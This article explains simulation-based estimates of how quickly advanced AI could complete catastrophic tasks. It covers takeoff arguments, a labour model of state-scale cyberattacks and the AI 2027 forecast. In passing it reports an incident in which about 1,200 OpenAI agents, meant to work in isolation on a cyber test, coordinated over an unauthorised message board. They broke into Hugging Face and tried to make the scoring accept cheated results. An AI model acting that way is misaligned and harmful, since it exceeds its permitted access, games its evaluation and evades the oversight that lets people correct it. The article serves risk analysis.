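# Simulation-based estimates of how fast advanced AI could complete catastrophic tasks

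## What these estimates measure

Estimates of catastrophic task duration are calculations of how long an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system would need to complete a catastrophic task, meaning one whose completion would cause or enable harm on a national or global scale. The usual examples are a very large cyberattack and the development of a new weapon. Researchers assume an AI system with specified abilities, then calculate the time from the start of the task to its completion. They usually repeat the calculation for human operators or a less capable machine for comparison.

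The result assumes that a system with those abilities exists and that it attempts the task, either on its own initiative or because someone directs it to. The models don't test these assumptions, which are addressed by other kinds of research.

### Duration, arrival and probability

Forecasts of when advanced AI will exist depend on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The large expert survey cited in the report has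 a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, so changing the definition moves the date by 69 years. An estimate of how long a task would take avoids this dispute, because it is the same whether the system arrives in 2028 or 2060, unless the world in which the system acts has changed in the meantime. But it still depends on a definition, because somebody must first specify what the system can do, and "human-level" could describe a wide range of abilities.

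Other models estimate how probable a catastrophe is. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a framework for such a model using fault trees, which engineers also use to study nuclear power plant safety. A fault tree has an unwanted outcome at the top and, below it, the events and conditions that could combine to produce it. Logic gates show whether all of the conditions must hold (AND) or at least one (OR). In Barrett and Baum's tree, the top outcome is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It happens only if six conditions all hold: an AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, people build the initial AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by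 itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to these conditions because they judged many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research. If each of the six conditions had a made-up probability of one half, and we generously assumed that they were independent, the probability of the catastrophe would be one in 64, or about 1.6%. That figure does not measure how long the catastrophe would take.

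The tree represents speed only as a choice between hard and soft takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which an AI improves from its starting point to superintelligence. Barrett and Baum call it hard if the AI improves too fast for people to intervene, and soft if it improves slowly enough that they can. They do not attach a number of days to either. The type of takeoff affects which safety measures can work. Some researchers have proposed shaping an AI's goals through reward and punishment as it grows, but Barrett and Baum point out that this requires a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, safety may depend entirely on what the designers built in beforehand.

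### Why the duration matters

The time a task takes is an upper limit on how long others have to notice it under way and stop it. Suppose a company reviews its AI systems' activity logs once a week. A task that takes three months spans about thirteen reviews, so reviewers could miss the signs in twelve of them and still catch it. A task that takes two days can start and finish between reviews, when even good reviewers would have little chance of stopping it. People usually have less time to act than the full duration, because the early steps of a project tend to look harmless and agreeing on a response takes time. They would have more time if they discovered preparations before the task started.

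Several writers have made the point about society as a whole. Sandberg (2018) lists gaps between the speed of systems and the speed of oversight among the risks of faster computation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would require decisions far faster than institutions were designed to make them, leaving no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

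An estimated duration means little unless it is compared with the time the defence needs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts cyberattacks with disease. Because cybersecurity is largely digital, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI systems and keep pace with each other. AI might also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to one recipient at a time. Three months of preparation is therefore slow if defenders only need to patch software, but fast if they need to produce a remedy in a factory.

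Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that if a slow takeoff leaves much more time for safety research, people who can influence events should generally push towards one, because far more safety work would get done. They argue that researchers choosing a topic today should nevertheless concentrate on fast takeoffs, where so little work would get done that each addition counts for more. By similar reasoning, safeguards that work without waiting for a human to react are plausibly worth most against individual tasks with short estimated durations.

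### The claims behind the models

The modelling responds to an older debate about how quickly AI might improve. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that happens over minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky (2008) put forward the premise, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that past a critical point self-improvement would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) quotes both passages as the position he sets out to test.

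Bostrom's argument is easiest to follow in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. He contrasts the fast takeoff with a moderate one, which takes months or years, and a slow one, which takes decades or centuries. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Effort should rise once a machine reaches human level, first because success attracts money and people, and later because the machine does most of the work of improving itself, a stage that begins at what Bostrom calls the crossover. If the difficulty falls or holds steady, growth accelerates. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he cannot rule out a slow one.

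The guide's writer rebuilt this argument in ten steps and did not think it held. The writer considered the weakest step to be the claim that either growth before the crossover would be explosive or the crossover is near. An example about Google shows how far away it might be. If Google made web searches 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to make a noticeable difference. The guide also includes an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that faster thought would not speed up progress much because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. Several of the models reflect a similar idea.

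Even someone who accepts every step of the argument gets a conclusion that ranges from minutes to years, so a planner cannot tell from the argument alone whether there would be time to convene a meeting or pass a law.

A more basic problem with using these claims to judge how fast a catastrophe could unfold is that they measure a different interval. Bostrom's interval, like Yudkowsky's, ends when the system becomes superintelligent, whereas the interval that matters for a catastrophic task begins when an already capable system starts work on it. Either can be short while the other is long. A machine might improve enormously in a week and then spend three years on a project that depends on slow laboratory work, or AI might improve gradually over decades and then be able to finish a large cyberattack in a day. Luuk separates the two intervals. His conditions for a fast catastrophe start with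 a superintelligent agent that already exists, and then cover whether that agent can quickly acquire the knowledge and control it lacks. Some of those who take rapid improvement most seriously also separate them. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI advances into months or less (months would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale), but they allow that generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

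### The basic quantities

A task's workload is the number of hours of skilled human labour it takes. Its calendar time is the time from start to finish, including nights, weekends and any days spent waiting for a reply from someone else. For example, if a skilled translator needs 200 hours to translate a manual, the workload is 200 hours. If the translator works 40 hours a week, the calendar time is five weeks.

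An AI system that does ten hours of human work in one hour has a speed factor of 10, so one copy would finish the manual in 20 hours. Ten copies would need two hours if the chapters divide evenly and nobody has to make the vocabulary consistent afterwards.

How much faster the machine is depends on the human baseline. Five weeks contain 840 hours, so the single copy finishes 42 times sooner than the lone translator. This ratio is higher than the speed factor of 10 because the machine works through the hours when the translator sleeps. Against a team of five, who would finish in a week, the same copy is 8.4 times faster. If the publisher takes a week to settle a query before anyone can complete the last chapter, the lone translator needs six weeks and the machine nearly eight days, a ratio of about five. Because the ratio varies this much with the same workload and speed factor, a claim that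 AI would do something "forty times faster" is hard to interpret without the baseline and the waiting time. In some simulations the baseline is a second, less capable agent rather than a person.

In practice nobody knows the workload or the speed factor exactly. Say that the workload could equally well be 100, 200 or 400 hours, and the speed factor 5, 10 or 20. One copy would then take the following number of hours:

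| Workload | Speed factor 5 | Speed factor 10 | Speed factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 200 hours | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 hours | 80 | 40 | 20 |

The middle values give 20 hours, but in three of the nine equally likely cases the job takes more than a day. The average is about 27 hours because the slow cases are further from 20 hours than the fast ones. A Monte Carlo simulation does the same thing on a larger scale. The modeller gives each input a range of possible values, a computer draws from those ranges at random many thousands of times, and the answers form a distribution.

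### Three kinds of model

The simplest models consist of a formula and one best guess for each input. If the work divides perfectly and never has to wait, calendar time equals the workload divided by the product of the number of copies and the speed factor. A labour model of state-linked cyberattacks takes roughly this form. Any reader can check such a calculation in a minute and substitute other numbers, which is useful when the inputs are open to dispute. But the answer looks more certain than it is. In the translation example, a point estimate of 20 hours would hide a range from 5 to 80.

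A Monte Carlo simulation of uncertain inputs shows that range and which input accounts for most of it, but it cannot correct a wrong formula. If the formula assumes that the work divides among copies and it does not, ten thousand draws will all be wrong in the same direction, and the distribution may still be misleadingly narrow. Statisticians call uncertainty about the formula structural uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the values of the inputs. The modeller must also decide whether the inputs vary together. The machine may be slower on projects that turn out larger than expected, and drawing size and speed independently would then understate the chance of a very long duration.

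Other researchers simulate an agent that acts step by step. It picks something to try, spends time on the attempt, succeeds or fails, and moves on to whatever the result makes possible. The modeller doesn't need a formula for the total duration, because running the simulation produces it. This suits tasks in which the order of the steps matters or the agent has to discover what to do, as in Luuk's search simulation, which uses 100 runs per setting and abstract units of time. In a Monte Carlo simulation of uncertain inputs, the spread of results reflects the modeller's ignorance of the true values, but across repeated runs of an agent at fixed settings, it reflects luck within an invented environment. More runs can give a very precise average for that environment, but they don't help establish whether the environment resembles the world.

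### The state of the evidence

The literature on task duration consists of a few studies, most of them preprints or reports on internet forums. Their writers generally set the inputs by judgement. Some inputs, such as the labour that went into a past human operation, are based on experience, but there is no experience on which to base others, such as the abilities of a superintelligent agent. Barrett and Baum's model was due to appear in a journal, but it contains no durations.

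No one has observed what these models estimate. The nearest recorded case may be an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each supposed to work in isolation on a test of cyber skills, coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. A single incident, far short of national harm, is very little to calibrate a model on. Sarma and colleagues complain that even AI forecasting, a much larger field, lacks resolved predictions to learn from and independent validation of its influential models. Both complaints apply even more to estimates of task duration.

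Barrett and Baum declined to put numbers on such things themselves, but they thought the stakes were a reason to quantify and the uncertainty was a reason to do so carefully. Their argument seems sound for task duration too, if readers treat the output as a consequence of stated assumptions. A planner who disputes a workload of 10,000 hours can enter 100,000 instead and see how the calendar time changes, which an estimate of "minutes, hours or days" does not allow.

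## Converting human working hours into machine time

A 2023 internet forum post by a research fellow models the labour behind state-linked cyberattacks. The author estimates how many hours of skilled work a past operation took, assumes that an AI system could do the same work, and divides the hours by the system's work rate to get a calendar time. The author considers anything between 1 and 100 days feasible and asks what kind of system would fall within that range.

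The model bases its human baseline on groups that security companies call advanced persistent threats. These groups have links to governments and put tens to hundreds of skilled people on a large operation for months or years. The model uses them because descriptions of AI catastrophes often included an enormous cyberattack but gave little idea of how much work it would take.

### The human baseline

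The main example is SolarWinds, an espionage operation that takes its name from the software company through which the attackers reached their victims. It lasted about 14 months, from October 2019 to December 2020. The author supposes that 200 people each worked on it for 40 hours a week over eight weeks:

200 × 40 × 8 = 64,000 hours

The inputs to this multiplication are uncertain. The author uses eight weeks, called an effective two months, because most of the staff would not have worked on the operation from beginning to end. That seems right, but the same reasoning is also consistent with four weeks or thirty. If all 200 people had worked for the full 14 months, or about 60 weeks, the total would be 480,000 hours.

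The figure of 200 people is reduced from one that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Smith testified that Microsoft had analysed all the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that "at least 1,000" engineers had worked on them. The model's author cut this to 200 because the executives who made such claims ran companies that the attackers had breached, and so had a reason to exaggerate. That is a good reason to lower the number, but it doesn't show how far to lower it. The author doesn't defend 200 any further and says that only the order of magnitude matters.

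Smith's number is also a headcount, and he did not say how long each engineer worked. A thousand engineers would supply 40,000 hours if each worked for one week, or about two million if each worked for a full working year. Smith told the senators that only the attacker knew everything the attacker had done.

The security blog Errata Security (2021) argued that if Microsoft would need 1,000 engineers to reproduce the operation, the attackers needed fewer than 100 skilled engineers. Its writer, a programmer and hacker, argued that reproducing a piece of software takes about ten times the effort of creating it, because the copyist has to meet a specification while the original programmer could build whatever was convenient. The writer had spent about six months on one popular program, and tools that estimate the cost of reproducing code valued it at several million dollars. The writer gave the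 same explanation for why large companies regularly pay about ten times what investors put into a start-up.

The blog was responding to a journalist's tweet about the hearing and took the 1,000 to be the number of engineers Microsoft would need to repeat the operation, but Smith's testimony described an estimate of how many people had actually worked on it. The blog's objection still partly applies if Microsoft's engineers reached that estimate by imagining how long they would have taken themselves, but the factor of ten is a rule of thumb from one person's experience. Neither Microsoft nor the blog had any record from the attackers.

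More importantly for the model, Errata Security argues that a group with a fixed target and a fixed goal would have had a much harder job than the SolarWinds attackers, who could take whatever opportunities came up over several years. The workload therefore depends on how many outcomes count as success. The labour model is meant for attacks on high-value victims such as government departments and critical infrastructure, and the hours spent on a more opportunistic operation may be too few for an attack on one particular victim of that kind.

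Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 and designed to sabotage equipment in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, is closer to that case. The model's author cites an estimate of ten engineers working for two to three years. *The Lessons of Stuxnet* (Kushner, 2013) attributes the estimate to Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky Lab, who thought a team of ten would have needed at least that long. At 2,000 working hours a year, this comes to between 40,000 and 60,000 hours, which the model's author describes more loosely as thousands to tens of thousands.

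Other estimates for the same program were much lower. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimated that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months, which is 5,000 to 10,000 hours. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported estimates of eight to ten people for six months. Part of the gap comes from what each estimate covers. Symantec left out managers, quality testing and the people who set up test systems and ran the server, and Schneier lists the laboratory separately. Nobody outside the project knows how many hours this additional work took, so it is unclear whether counting it would close the gap.

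The table below converts the estimates into hours. Only the labour model includes a working time for SolarWinds, so the other SolarWinds rows use its figure of eight weeks.

| Estimate | People | Working time each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, Smith's headcount | 1,000 | 8 weeks | 320,000 |
| SolarWinds, labour model | 200 | 8 weeks | 64,000 |
| SolarWinds, upper limit from Errata Security | 100 | 8 weeks | 32,000 |
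| Stuxnet, Schouwenberg | 10 | 2 to 3 years | 40,000 to 60,000 |
| Stuxnet, Schneier | 8 to 10 | 6 months | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| Stuxnet, Symantec | 5 to 10 | 6 months | 5,000 to 10,000 |

The model's author estimates 64,000 working hours for SolarWinds but starts every calculation from 10,000, which the author presents as a lower bound for this kind of attack. The 10,000 figure is based on the author's guess that acquiring the computing infrastructure alone would take months or years. In the closing pages, the author instead puts the lower bound at tens of thousands of hours.

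A reader on the forum thought even 10,000 hours was somewhat high for a human team. The reader argued that teams vary enormously in quality and that careers in offensive security don't attract the strongest candidates, so the historical record may reflect mediocre teams. The author accepted much of this, replying that an exceptional team might need hundreds to thousands of hours and a poor one hundreds of thousands, but added that a figure in the hundreds seemed implausible. If an exceptional team could do the job in 3,000 hours, 10,000 isn't a lower bound, just a round number near the bottom of the published estimates, which run from 5,000 to 320,000 hours. Calendar time changes in proportion, so the highest estimate implies 64 times as long as the lowest.

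### The formula

Like the simplest models, this one divides the workload W by the number of copies N and the speed factor V. It adds a fourth input, F, for the share of the system's effort that goes into the task. The calendar time T is

T = W / (N × V × F)

A single copy that works at human speed and does nothing else has N, V and F all equal to 1. A 10,000-hour workload takes it 10,000 hours, or 417 days of running day and night. A person who works 40 hours a week would need 250 weeks, or nearly five years. If the work divides evenly among 100 copies, the time falls to 100 hours. If each copy is also five times as fast as a person, it falls to 20 hours. But if only one hundredth of the system's effort goes into the task, the time rises to 2,000 hours, or 83 days.

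N × V × F is the number of people, working without a break, whom the system could replace on this task. In the last example it is five, even though the system has 100 copies, because most of its effort goes to other work.

F affects the author's results more than N or V does because its plausible values cover a very wide range, although doubling any of the three halves the time. The author uses values of F from 0.001 to 0.1, and a system working on the task full time has an F of 1. One of the author's cases has ten copies, a speed factor of 5 and an F of 0.001. The product is 0.05, so the task takes 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. The same ten copies working on nothing else would need 200 hours, a little over eight days.

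### An error in the published table

The paper has a table of three systems, each with a workload of 10,000 hours, and a separate calculation for the 23-year case. Recalculating all four gives the following results.

| N | V | F | N × V × F | Published time | Recalculated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 hours (4 days) | 10,000 hours (417 days) |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 2,000 hours (11 weeks) | 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) |
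| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) |
| 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.05 | about 23 years | 200,000 hours (about 23 years) |

The published time of 100 hours for ten copies with a speed factor of 10 is too short by a factor of 100. The calculation probably omits F, because 10,000 / (10 × 10) is exactly 100.

The mistaken value of four days is well inside the author's feasible range of 1 to 100 days, but the correct value of 417 days is far outside it. Only one of the three systems in the table, the one with 100 copies, therefore falls within the range. The six-minute system is too fast, and the author sets such systems aside because it is hard to think of any way to monitor or prevent an attack that quick.

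A reader could have caught the error with either of two quick checks. First, going from ten copies to a hundred multiplies N by ten, while V halves and F stays the same. The larger system therefore does five times as much work per hour and should finish in a fifth of the time, but the published table lists it as taking twenty times as long. Second, when the product of N, V and F equals 1, the calendar time must equal the workload, so 100 hours cannot be right for a workload of 10,000 hours.

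Comparing the table with the surrounding text would not have revealed the error, because the text repeats the 100 hours. The same risk exists for any model summarised in a few worked examples. Readers remember and quote "four days", even though the formula a few lines away contradicts it. Anyone reusing such a table should recalculate every row from the stated inputs, including the rows that look reasonable.

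Recalculating the figures does not test whether the inputs are sensible. For example, the six-minute figure is arithmetically correct, but it uses an F of 0.1, which the author elsewhere calls far too large. The same system would take an hour with an F of 0.01.

### What the formula assumes

The workload is measured in hours of work by skilled hackers, but the author imagines a system with the broad abilities of an ordinary person and no special training in cyber operations. The author suggests that some number of ordinary people could replace one specialist. If it took five, the workload would rise from 10,000 to 50,000 hours, and the 100-copy system would need 417 days instead of 83. The author leaves out this adjustment and describes the result as a worst case.

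Some tasks require a rare skill, and no number of people without it can complete them. Schouwenberg told Kushner that perhaps ten programmers in the world could have engineered how another program, Flame, spread. If he was right, a thousand competent programmers without that skill would never have finished, yet the formula gives a finite time for any positive N, V and F.

Skill can also shorten the work. In the forum exchange, the author guessed that a general system might match a hacker at the 60th percentile and need tens of thousands of hours, while a specially trained one might match the 95th percentile and need only thousands. So W depends on the system as well as the task. Someone who both raises the speed factor and lowers the workload because a new system is more skilled counts the improvement twice.

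AI skill is usually measured on much shorter tasks. The research organisation METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper end of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. A workload of 10,000 hours is 625 times as long as 16 hours. This doesn't show that the workload is out of reach, because people split large projects into smaller jobs, but somebody or something has to choose the jobs and combine the results. The labour model assumes that the system can do this as well as people can.

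The formula also assumes that the work divides perfectly among the copies, although some steps can't begin until others have finished. And it assumes that the machines waste as much effort on failed attempts as people do. An estimate based on everyone's working hours already includes time spent on dead ends, so an AI system would need more than W hours of work if it failed more often than the human staff, and fewer if it failed less often.

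### How many copies?

The author's illustrative examples use between 10 and 1,000 copies. Other writers have tried to calculate how many copies a developer could run, starting from the fact that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it.

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence estimated how many tasks OpenAI's GPT-4 could work on at once using the chips that trained it. The essay took an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the training and assumed that the training lasted four months, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The model needs roughly 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so the same chips could produce about three million tokens per second. That is enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens per second each. The chips would not have enough memory for 300,000 copies of the model, but one stored copy can serve many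 tasks at once.

The essay then projected two generations ahead, assuming each new model had ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ten times the training data. Each generation would need 100 times the computing power to train but only ten times as much to run, so the number of simultaneous tasks would grow tenfold per generation, reaching tens of millions. The projection predates the training of GPT-5 and describes hypothetical models, not the ones OpenAI later sold under those names.

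Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* used a similar method and reached a larger number. It assumed that the first system with human-level intellectual abilities would arrive around 2036, and concluded that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

If 300 million such copies worked only on a 10,000-hour project at human speed, the labour model's formula would put the calendar time at 0.12 seconds, too short for any copy to read its instructions. Neither essay uses its number this way, but the calculation shows that the formula breaks down long before N reaches the size that computing power might allow. More copies stop helping once every separate piece of work has been assigned, and the formula has no term for the number of pieces.

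N and V also draw on the same computing power. Planned Obsolescence suggests that a developer able to run ten million copies at human speed might instead run one million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times. The product of N and V is the same in all three cases, so the labour model gives the same calendar time. In practice, the smaller, faster workforce would have an advantage whenever one task depends on another. Raising both N and V to describe a better-equipped developer is realistic only if that developer would have enough computing power for both.

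By 2026 researchers could compare these guesses with counts of real agents, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for METR. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

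The 1,200 is the total for a week, so fewer agents may have been running at any given moment. If all 700 participants had run without a break for the full seven days, they would have accumulated about 118,000 agent-hours, nearly twelve times the labour model's workload. The real total was probably much lower, and there is no established rate for converting agent-hours into human hours. According to Greenblatt, the agents needed less than four hours to find a general way of cheating on their test, then spent several days trying to make the scoring system accept the results. These durations don't give a speed factor either, because that would require knowing how long people take to do the same things.

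The 1,200 agents sent seventy thousand messages, about 58 each or eight a day, which gives some idea of how much they had to coordinate. The labour model includes no time for writing or reading these messages. W already includes the time human staff spend on meetings and correspondence, but a system with many more members than the human team could need more coordination than that.

CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's published count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is 300 times the number of copies in the labour model's 83-day case, but far below the numbers in the older essays. The count covers one platform at one company and was not meant to measure how many agents the company's chips could run in total.

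N should be the number of copies that can work usefully on the same task. A count of everything running on a platform is at most an upper limit on N. With N at 30,000 and V and F both at 1, a 10,000-hour project would take 20 minutes, but the 30,000 count does not justify that conclusion because it covers research and engineering work across a company rather than a single project.

### How fast is each copy?

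The labour model uses speed factors of 5, 10 and 1,000. In 2023, its author thought 5 was a reasonable expectation for general-purpose models about a decade later. To test a speed factor, researchers need to time people and machines on the same work.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a security contest in which AI agents and human teams attempted the same 20 puzzles. Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, ran it with the training company Hack The Box over 48 hours in March 2025. Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one puzzle. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, and the best of them came 20th overall. Teams that solved the same number of puzzles were ranked by speed, so the teams above it had either solved all 20 or solved 19 in less time.

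Petrov and Volkov found that the AI entrants were about as fast as the top human teams. The organisers were surprised that people had kept up. Some of the fast human players said they had years of experience in such contests and already knew the standard ways of solving the puzzles. Most AI entrants did better than most human teams, so whether AI looked faster than people depended on which teams it was compared with.

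The contest results don't translate directly into a speed factor, because the contest measured each entry as a whole and the labour model's formula needs speed and N separately. An agent that keeps pace with a team of five does the work of five people, but if it runs several processes in parallel, part of its apparent speed should be counted in N.

The contest wasn't a controlled experiment. The organisers wanted to make it easy for AI teams to take part, so they chose puzzles that an agent could solve without interacting with other machines, and they set the difficulty so that one of their earlier agents would solve about half. In a larger contest later that month, about two thirds of the puzzles required such interaction. The best AI entrant solved 20 of 62 and ranked 859th in a field of more than 8,000 human teams, which put it in roughly the top tenth.

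Petrov and Volkov estimated from the larger contest that AI agents could solve half of the puzzles that took a median participant about an hour. The human times ran from when a participant first opened a puzzle to when they submitted the answer. Someone who opened a puzzle in the evening and solved it in ten minutes the next morning would have a recorded time of perhaps twelve hours. These times are therefore closer to calendar time than to workload, and using them as W would overstate the human work.

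The elapsed time also leaves out preparation. The team behind the highest-ranked agent in the 48-hour contest had spent about 500 hours developing its software. Another entrant, who also solved 19 puzzles, had spent 17 hours. A developer can reuse such software, so counting all 500 hours toward one contest would overstate the work involved. But if a catastrophic task needed specialised tools that did not yet exist, the hours spent building them should count toward its workload.

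An AI-safety research project allows a rough comparison over a longer period. According to gentic.news's account of Anthropic's published figures, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap using 800 compute-hours, while two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed about 0.29 percentage points per person-hour. If a compute-hour means one agent running for an hour, the agents closed about 0.12 percentage points per agent-hour, which implies a speed factor of roughly 0.4.

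This estimate is crude and probably too low. The last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first, and the agents closed nearly all of it while the people closed less than a quarter. It is also unclear whether one compute-hour equals one hour of one agent's work. The example is useful mainly because the agents achieved four times as much as the people even though, on this reading, each agent made slower progress per hour. Eight hundred hours of work take one agent 33 days and ten agents a little over three days, so a project can finish quickly even if each copy is slow.

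Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If these came from the 30,000 agents on its main platform, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. This is slow for a machine, and it is a reason to doubt that agents of this kind run at anything like the labour model's extreme value of 1,000. However, the rate is not itself a speed factor, since a single decision might replace ten seconds of a programmer's work or an afternoon's.

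The table below puts these observations into the formula, keeping the author's workload of 10,000 hours and an F of 0.01. The speed factors are 0.4 (from the research project), 1 (parity with a person) and 5 (the author's value).

| Copies | V = 0.4 | V = 1 | V = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (labour model) | 1,042 days | 417 days | 83 days |
| 1,200 (Hugging Face incident) | 87 days | 35 days | 7 days |
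| 30,000 (Anthropic's platform) | 3.5 days | 33 hours | 7 hours |

Replacing the author's speed factor with the lowest estimate makes the task 12.5 times slower, while replacing the author's 100 copies with Anthropic's 30,000 makes it 300 times faster. On these figures, the 2023 guess about the number of copies was much further from what companies now run than the guess about speed. But the times in the bottom row hold only if the project can be divided evenly among the 30,000 copies, so that each gets a piece that would take a person 20 minutes and never has to wait for another copy.

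## When the system gets faster during the work

The fixed-speed formula divides all the work by one speed factor, which assumes that the system's speed stays constant. This is reasonable for a job that takes a few days. During a project lasting a year or more, the developer would probably replace the system with better versions, and the later parts would go faster than the early ones. The formula would then overstate the calendar time if it used a speed factor measured on the first day.

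To allow for this, a modeller can cut the work into small pieces, divide each piece by the speed factor that applies when the system reaches it, and add up the results. In addition to the inputs for the fixed-speed formula, this requires the final speed and a rule for how the speed rises to that level.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is the best-known calculation of this kind. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligent AI appears by the end of 2027. The task in the forecast is building more capable AI. Finishing a better model harms nobody by itself, but it could come before a catastrophic task if the new system can do things that its predecessor could not.

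### The AI 2027 forecast

The forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", which Kokotajlo and Lifland assume arrives in March 2027, and passes through three further milestones. They estimate how many years human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They also assign each milestone a research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. A simulation draws the human-only years at random and converts them to calendar time using a speed-up that rises from one milestone's value to the next.

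| Milestone | Human-only years to the next milestone: median (80% interval) | Research speed-up | Projected arrival: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, but is faster and runs in many copies | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the whole job of AI research | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
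| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The median time from the first milestone to the last is about a year, but the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. The medians for the three gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to nine months. The total has a longer median because each gap has some chance of being extremely long, and one long gap is enough to delay the last milestone.

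Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about the first two gaps. The forecasters' combined medians were longer, at 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second.

The research speed-up differs from the speed factor V of the labour model. By definition, the superhuman AI researcher does tasks 30 times as fast as the best human, and 30 copies of it run for every researcher at the company. In the labour model, that amounts to 900 times the workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software would improve only 25 times as fast, mainly because the experiments need computing power. Applying the factor of 25 to a different kind of project assumes that the project has the same bottlenecks as AI research.

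### Where the inputs came from

For the first speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would become about 100 times faster while most other parts of research would not. They then guessed how much this would speed up a laboratory's research overall. Concentrating the laboratory's chips on one urgent project at a time might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Smaller experiments and less waste might each multiply the speed by 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments might multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. They also multiplied by 0.8 to 1 because the copies would share blind spots. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

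The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

One of these starts by assuming that every researcher at the company becomes 30 times faster, which leaves each with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work uses more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. That reduces the 30-fold speed-up to roughly sevenfold. Their formula gives 26%, which would make it nearly eightfold, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties. They then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as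 the best researcher, and reduced the result for lack of diversity.

The other method uses an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how many times faster progress would be with 30 copies of every colleague, each working at 30 times human speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because the question covered progress from additional chips as well as from software, and multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for talent.

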